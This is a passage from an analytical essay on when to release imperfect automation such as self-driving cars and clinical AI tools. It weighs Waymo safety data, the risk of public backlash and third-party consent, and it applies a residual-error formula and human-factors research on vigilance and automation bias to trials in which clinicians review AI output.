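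These figures are for injuries and crashes, while RAND counted deaths. Even so, they fall in or near the range that RAND called nearly perfect, and Waymo achieved them while its cars were very rare. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, while people drove 222 billion in the same places and years, or roughly 4,400 miles for every Waymo mile. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread deployment was implausible, but it seems to have happened about 14 years before the date in their late-release scenario.

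It has happened only for taxis within chosen service areas, though, and a car sold to the public would have to handle far more places. Waymo also tests its software on public roads before offering rides to the public. When it enters a new city, the software first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries employees without one, and then carries the public. Waymo's record is therefore evidence that a developer can learn from a narrow release, but not that it could learn as much without any release.

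A narrow release helps few people. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have been. Earlier, when its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo calculated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If Americans could have bought equally good cars, the benefit would have been many times larger.

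Kalra herself has proposed a middle course between narrow and unlimited release. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra suggest capping the number of Level 4 and 5 cars that a manufacturer may sell, perhaps at 5,000 at first and then at 20,000, and raising the cap only when the fleet has met a safety standard. They want to collect evidence without turning customers into "human guinea pigs".

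### Backlash

Early release may also provoke a backlash that keeps safer cars off the road. Kalra warned in RAND's article that a crash by even a fairly safe automated car "could grind the industry to a halt", with potentially the greatest loss of life of all. Groves told Said that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". Their model has no input for backlash, though a user could imitate it by making the cars spread more slowly. In their report, Kalra and Groves are more cautious than the 500 scenarios would suggest. They concede that releasing cars that are just better than the average driver may be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and suggest that a middle ground might save the most lives.

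Self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would still give the public much to be angry about. If they had done all of America's driving in 2016, when more than 37,000 people died in crashes, about 33,000 people would still have died, all in crashes where software was driving. Koopman and Widen cite work by Peng Liu and others, which found that a car four to five times as safe as a human driver would be tolerable, but that it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted.

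Backlash has so far hit individual companies harder than the technology. A Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in May 2016, and Tesla went on selling the system despite intense press coverage. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) lists a Cruise incident among those that set off widespread debate about safety, but it also reports that Waymo's service was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. CBT News notes that Waymo has kept entering new markets despite recalls and federal scrutiny.

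A 20-year freeze now looks unlikely for cars as safe as Waymo's, but local resistance continues. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals, residents protested, and San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder asked California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate there. If an unusually safe service meets this reaction, a system only slightly better than people would probably meet a worse one.

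Some safety officials would rather change the public's expectations than delay the cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains that people expect automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands a year. He is right that this is inconsistent, but a regulator choosing a release date has to plan for how the public will react, because a backlash delays the better version just as long even if it is unreasonable. Goodall argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that a developer who aims to save lives has to earn the public's trust by making cars behave acceptably, even if that takes longer.

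Even without a scandal, early release can delay the adoption of a better version if owners can't upgrade the cars they have already bought. Cars stuck with the 2020 software could still be making the same mistakes well into the 2030s.

### The break-even chance of a scandal

Suppose people working unaided make 1,000 harmful errors a year. A supervised tool would cut these by 10% now, and a version due in three years would cut them by 60%. Releasing the supervised tool now would avoid 100 errors a year for three years, or 300 in all.

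Now suppose that an early scandal would delay the better version by two years. Each year without it means 600 errors that it would have prevented, so a scandal costs 1,200. If p is the chance of a scandal, early release comes out ahead only as long as

300 > 1,200 × p, so p < 300 ÷ 1,200 = 25%

This calculation assumes that the scandal breaks at the end of the three years and also ends the use of the supervised tool. Other assumptions change the threshold substantially.

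| Change to the example | Errors early release avoids if there is no scandal | Errors a scandal costs | Break-even chance of a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |
| The supervised tool stays in use during the delay | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| The scandal breaks at once, so the 300 are lost too | 300 | 1,500 | 20% |
| The better version is one year away | 100 | 1,200 | 8% |
| The better version is ten years away | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83% |
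| The scandal delays the better version by 20 years | 300 | 12,000 | 2.5% |
| Early use brings the better version forward by six months | 550 | 1,200 | 46% |

The length of the wait matters here for the same reason as in RAND's scenarios. If the better version is a year away, even a small risk of scandal justifies waiting, but if it is ten years away, early release is better unless a scandal is very likely. Learning from early use also strengthens the case for early release. If it brings the better version forward by six months, the supervised tool avoids 250 errors in two and a half years, and the better version avoids another 300 in the half-year gained.

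Nobody knows the chance of a scandal, and the cases above are too few to estimate it. A developer can still use the calculation to see which facts would change the decision. For instance, a company that expects a much better version next year needs to be very confident that releasing the current one won't cause an outcry.

If the supervised tool makes results 10% worse, early release causes 300 extra errors even without a scandal. The only remaining argument for early release is that lessons from using the tool could help improve it sooner. If early use brought the better version forward by six months, people would suffer 250 extra errors first and avoid 300 later, a net reduction of 50. Koopman and Widen recognise this reasoning, which accepts a higher death rate now in exchange for safer technology later. They suspect that the car industry relies on it indirectly when it resists regulation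 by citing the lives it will save.

### Whose consent is missing

Someone who buys a partly reliable car agrees to some of the risk, at least if the seller has described it honestly, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to any. Sparrow and Howard hold that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to impose risks on others without their consent. They admit that everyone who drives already imposes such risks, so the lack of consent can't by itself rule out automated cars.

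They conclude that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They think human driving should become illegal once the cars are safer for third parties, because anyone who drives then exposes others to a needless risk. On this view, the cyclist has little reason to complain about a car that is less likely to hit her than its owner would be at the wheel.

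She has good grounds if the car is more dangerous than its owner and the company is relying on what it will learn. Koopman and Widen say such a release transfers risk from future road users to present ones. They add that a planner should discount the future benefit because it comes later and may never come. In the example above, if early use has only an even chance of bringing the better version forward, early release leads on average to 125 more errors instead of 50 fewer. A hospital could at least ask its patients before taking such a gamble with a new tool, but a carmaker cannot ask everyone its cars will pass.

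## When a human reviewer reduces errors and when review adds them

A doctor's patients gain from an imperfect AI tool only if the doctor makes fewer harmful mistakes with it than without it. Review removes errors when the doctor corrects the tool's wrong answers, but it adds errors when the doctor overrules right ones.

### Review as a filter

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases. The overseer notices and corrects a share d of those errors, which is the detection rate, so e(1 − d) of all cases stay wrong. In the other 1 − e of cases the tool is right, but the overseer replaces a share f of these correct outputs with incorrect ones. Such replacements are wrong overrides. The error rate that remains after review, the residual error, is the sum of the two:

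residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate would be e, so review helps only if the residual error is lower than that:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e, which simplifies to e·d > (1 − e)·f

The errors that the overseer removes have to outnumber the errors that she adds.

Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor who checks its drafts catches 80% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct drafts. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 9 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 29 errors, or 2.9%. Her hospital then buys a better version that is wrong in only 4% of cases. Because it is nearly always right, she reads its drafts less closely and catches only 20% of its errors. She now corrects 8 of the 40 wrong drafts and still spoils 1% of the 960 correct ones, or 9.6 on average, so the error rate rises to 4.16%. That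 is higher than with the old tool, and slightly higher than the 4% the hospital would get by using the new tool without her review.

The detection rate needed to justify review climbs steeply as the tool improves. With wrong overrides fixed at 1%, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Tool's error rate | Detection rate above which review reduces errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 24% |
| 2% | 49% |
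| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | None: review adds errors even if the overseer catches every mistake |

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. A reviewer of brain scans who catches a few more bleeds but raises many false alarms may be worth having, even though she increases the total number of errors. Similarly, a driver who takes over from software that was working properly usually just keeps driving, so wrong overrides do little harm and the result depends mostly on the detection rate.

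### Shared blind spots and the cost of checking

A reviewer can catch far fewer of a tool's errors than you would expect from her own accuracy. If a tool and a doctor each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But if they get the same hard cases wrong, both will be wrong in 10%, and her review will catch none of the tool's errors.

Breast screening shows how far experts' errors overlap. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of Danish mammograms, the first radiologist to read a scan caught 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%. If two such readers had missed cancers independently, together they would have caught about 87% (1 − 0.363²). Arbitration may have dismissed some correct suspicions, but much of the gap probably comes from cancers that are hard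 for anyone to see.

AI tools can be weakest on the cancers that human reviewers miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a mammography tool gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan has been read as normal. Flagging nearly half of interval cancers would still be valuable, and some may not have been visible on the scan at all.

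A tool can also cause errors that its user wouldn't have made alone. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe software that highlights targets on a radar screen. If the software fails to highlight a target, an experienced operator may overlook it, even though he would have spotted it without help.

Some errors can't be caught by reading, however careful the overseer is. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a made-up reference, which can look exactly like a real one, so only a search of the literature can expose it. The paper cites a finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. A lawyer who looks up every case in an AI-drafted brief can catch nearly all the invented ones, but this may take her as long as writing the brief herself. If she skims instead, she saves the time but catches almost none of them.

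### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments used different measures of performance, so the paper converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

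If nobody would let a tool work unchecked, the alternative to supervised release is a person working without it, and the average result favours release. Comparing the supervised tool with the AI alone matters later, when someone has to decide whether the reviewer still improves the results.

The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, though still better than people alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

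One of the pooled studies found both effects within a single design. Participants judged bird photographs and hotel reviews using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The tool's error rate was 27% in both tasks. Human judgement cut it to 10% for the birds but raised it to 31% for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI with little regard for whether it is right. Their hypothesis fits the formula, because expertise should raise the detection rate and lower the rate of wrong overrides.

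Most of these studies were short experiments, some with paid online workers, and their results varied greatly. They provide little evidence about how a radiologist performs in her third year of using the same tool. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations, because it uses the higher of the human's and the AI's solo scores in each experiment, which tends to include some good luck.

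Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

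### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each physician's plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

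Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or a small loss. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the unaided physicians was 16 points.

This trial's design can't show that doctors spoil good AI advice, although people often cite the trial as proof. The physicians could ask a chatbot whatever they liked, rather than reviewing GPT-4's finished answer, while GPT-4 alone was given a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The physicians may have asked poor questions, or received the right diagnosis and dismissed it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested these explanations. The solo result also comes from only three runs, and its confidence interval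 runs from 2 to 30 points. Doctors had written up the cases as tidy summaries, so GPT-4 did not have to question or examine a patient.

Later trials found more benefit from combining physicians with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. They scored 6.5 points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but also took about two minutes longer per case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of cases unaided and in 75% with an AI assistant.

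*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring d and f. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists were each shown 20 cases. Some worked unaided, and others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis in one of three formats: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning format raised accuracy most, by 12.2 percentage points over the unaided group.

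In that format, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases. The radiologists overrode 6% to 9% of its correct diagnoses and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, though they would have beaten it comfortably if every rejection had led to the right answer. In 100 such assessments, they would have changed at most about 7 of the 80 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so to end up behind GPT-4 they must have corrected fewer than about 7 of the 20 wrong ones. Many of them noticed that something was off but didn't know the correct diagnosis.

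The ranked list did worse. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The layout of the advice can therefore greatly change the detection rate, even with the same model and similar doctors.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence that combining AI with human review can succeed comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk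 score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

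Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. The trial's main aim was to show that the rate of interval cancers would be no more than 20% higher with AI. It narrowly met that aim, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The lower rate in the AI group could easily be chance.

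The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but its value to patients is less certain. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

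MASAI shows that radiologists can do at least as well with AI while reading far fewer scans. It doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by software alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every scan. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as non-inferior. The radiologist seems to have added only a little in that study.

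### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a clinic chain in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having an AI tool review clinicians' work. Its clinicians, most of whom have three years of training and a year's internship, still examine patients, write notes and make every decision. The tool, AI Consult, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the notes in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore if it has moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on if it has a serious concern.

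The formula still applies, but e is now the clinician's error rate. An error counts as detected only if the tool flags it and the clinician acts on the flag. A wrong override happens when the clinician abandons a sound decision because of a false alarm.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the decision-support tool AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

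The tool needed support to achieve this. Penda also ran it in shadow mode for the other group, recording the alerts that those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who saw the warnings were barely acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

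OpenAI funded the study, and its employees co-wrote it with others. The raters judged written notes, and when two of them rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients did not report a clear benefit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later randomised trial at Penda was designed to measure harm to patients directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45%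 lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease, though the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Expert reviewers did judge the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better in the AI group. They also rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed 57.3%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. This time the trial team had added no incentives to encourage use. Clinicians therefore erred mainly by failing to act on good advice, rather than by accepting bad advice.

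### What the successful arrangements share

In both Sweden and Kenya, the person had direct access to the case. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the Kenyan clinicians examined their patients and wrote down their findings before receiving the tool's feedback. Someone who starts from a finished answer is less likely to notice what it omits. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists anchoring on a first impression among the untested explanations for the GPT-4 result, and a finished answer from a tool might have the same effect. Some screening programmes go further and keep the radiologists' judgement separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's result, and that any scan the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if the radiologists had passed it.

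Both arrangements also distributed human attention unevenly. MASAI reserved the second radiologist for the riskiest scans, and Penda reserved its pop-ups for serious problems. When Penda set the alert threshold too low in testing, it found that clinicians might begin to ignore the alerts. Experiments in *AutoAnalysis* that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those in which both did the whole task. These findings don't prove that any particular feature caused the success, because no trial varied the features one at a time, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own comparison as exploratory.

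Penda also measured whether its clinicians responded to the alerts. Most organisations that promise human oversight could do the same, but may not. Without that measurement, Penda's tool would have had almost no effect on treatment errors, even though it was capable and a person was in charge.

### When the tool outperforms its overseer

When a tool is more accurate than the person checking it, even careful, well-meaning review can easily make its output worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls this "badbettering", after the German *verschlimmbessern*, and gives examples from baggage screening, face matching and medicine. The article, which draws on work by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) on highly reliable decision aids, suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate how good the aid is, and dismiss advice from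 an AI that they would accept from a human.

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the overseer cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. She would do best to accept them all. Rejecting about one answer in ten, to match the error rate, may feel more responsible, but if she picks those at random, she corrects 1 error in 100 cases and spoils 9 correct answers, so her accuracy drops to 82%. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with the help of an aid. Only those who had been told that it was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

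A better response is to have the overseer review only the cases where she can help. In the earlier example, the tool is wrong in 4% of cases, and the overseer catches 20% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. If the tool can identify the hardest tenth of cases, and three-quarters of its errors fall there, she reviews 10 cases in every 100, of which 3 are wrong. On average she corrects 0.6 errors and adds 0.07, so the residual error falls to 3.47%, compared with 4.16% when she reviewed everything. If the lighter workload lets her examine those ten cases properly and catch 80% of the errors, the residual error falls to 1.67%.

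Nobody checks the other 90 cases, which still contain one error. Selective review also works only if the tool can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it assigns high confidence to wrong answers, it will send the overseer the wrong cases, and a change such as a new scanner may produce errors that its confidence scores don't reflect. Auditing a sample of the unreviewed cases can reveal these errors.

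A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool overall can also remain useful if she has information the tool lacks. A doctor who learns that her patient has stopped taking his tablets has a good reason to overrule a recommendation that depends on him taking them. A general feeling that the tool might be wrong is a much weaker reason, and it becomes weaker as the tool improves.

Selective review is harder to arrange in a car. A second reader can check a mammogram later, but a driver needs time to take over, and the software may not detect a dangerous situation until it is too late to hand over control.

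## Why people stop checking a tool that is usually right

The doctor who caught 80% of an old tool's errors but only 20% of a better tool's was hypothetical. Psychologists have measured real lapses like this in radar operators, pilots and doctors since the 1940s, and critics of supervised release base an argument on them.

1. Supervised release is safe only if the overseer notices the tool's rare, serious errors.
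2. The more reliable a tool becomes, the smaller the share of its errors that people notice.
3. So supervision weakens as the tool improves.

Weaker supervision doesn't always make results worse, because the tool may improve faster than its overseer deteriorates. If an overseer who used to catch a fraction d of the errors stops checking altogether, the tool's error rate has to fall by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − d) to make up for her absence. That factor is 5 if she used to catch 80% of the errors and 100 if she used to catch 99%. (This ignores the benefit of ending her wrong overrides.) If the tool improves enough for her to stop checking, but by less than that factor, it does more harm than the version it replaced. The objection is therefore strongest when the tool is good but not yet excellent and the overseer used to be very careful.

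### How checking breaks down

People pay less attention the longer they watch. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed markedly more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch.

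Rare targets are hard to spot, even for someone who has just started looking. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. If the same holds for reviewing an AI system's work, each improvement in the system makes reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

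An overseer may also check less because checking finds too few errors to be worth the time. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to check a draft properly. If one draft in ten is wrong, she finds one error per half hour of checking. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes five hours, and if one in a thousand is wrong, it takes fifty. With patients waiting, she would be right to spend some of that time on them. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that we should call an operator complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal observer would, given how often the system fails.

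But overseers rarely know how often the system fails. A driver who has gone 5,000 miles without a failure can be 95% confident only that the car fails less than about once every 1,700 miles. Her experience fits a car that fails every 10,000 miles about as well as one that fails every million miles, though she ought to watch the first far more closely.

Even an overseer who is not bored and has not calculated that checking isn't worth the effort can miss errors through anchoring, because the first answer a person sees narrows what they look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) recounts an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest scan for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, many after looking straight at it. In another experiment Shin describes, physicians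 who received wrong advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice. This happened whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague, so the problem is partly due to taking advice at all.

Skill fades more slowly, over months or years, as people stop doing the task themselves. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, distinguish this deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to reason without it. Practice that might restore a doctor's lost skill would not be enough for one who never learned it.

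These problems need different remedies. A shorter shift may restore a radiologist's vigilance, but she can still anchor on the first answer she sees.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, brought several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She began with designers who think the human operator is unreliable and try to replace him. They automate what they can and leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate. He also has to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

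Bainbridge thought the monitoring job was impossible. She cited vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers could make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also pointed out that a company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

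Operators who monitor an automated plant lose their skills without practice, yet they have to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors won't have.

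Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. She suggested giving operators a period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. She did not conclude that companies should wait for perfect automation.

### Complacency as a problem of attention

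Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical experiment on complacency, participants steer a simple flight simulator and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They must also catch any fault the system misses. Participants catch fewer of these faults when the system's reliability is constant than when it varies. The problem largely disappears when watching the gauges is their only task.

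Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency as a way of dividing attention. It occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and a run of successes encourages the operator to give the automated task less. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which van Zyl (2026) defines for clinicians in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt it. Parasuraman and Manzey trace these errors largely to attention. Some people never look up the contradictory information, and others look at it without taking it in. Experts make both kinds of error,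 and working in a team doesn't remove them. Their review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent these errors, so reminding a driver or doctor to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before rating each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

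The last column of the table applies the residual-error formula to those 40 mammograms. The suggestions alone had an error rate of 30%.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

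Experience more than doubled the detection rate, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They improved on the suggestions by about one percentage point, while the other two groups made the results worse. All three groups also disagreed with nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the system.

No AI was involved, and these figures don't predict how radiologists perform in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Rarer errors would do less total damage, though the research on rare targets suggests that radiologists would catch a smaller share of them. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the experiment didn't measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. Some of the gap between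 the columns must therefore come from the help of correct suggestions. A study of 223 health professionals did include an unaided baseline, and Liu, Han and colleagues report that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when the AI hadn't marked them. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict this, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

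Doctors using language models show a similar weakness, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

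The score averages all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group used them. The trial shows that the course didn't fully protect physicians from the errors. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group, which might have done even worse.

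Doctors sometimes make the same error as a tool without relying on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) estimated how often this happens by running the assistant in shadow mode, with its suggestions hidden, during the unassisted consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they could not. Most of the matches would therefore probably have occurred without the assistant, because the same cases misled both doctors and software. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points suggests overreliance, but it could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

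Doctors in that trial still made better diagnoses overall with the assistant, though one of the paper's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. In an exploratory analysis, the gains were largest in the hardest quarter of cases, while in the easiest quarter doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. A tool can add little where doctors would have been right anyway, but it can still lead them to abandon the right answer.

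### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

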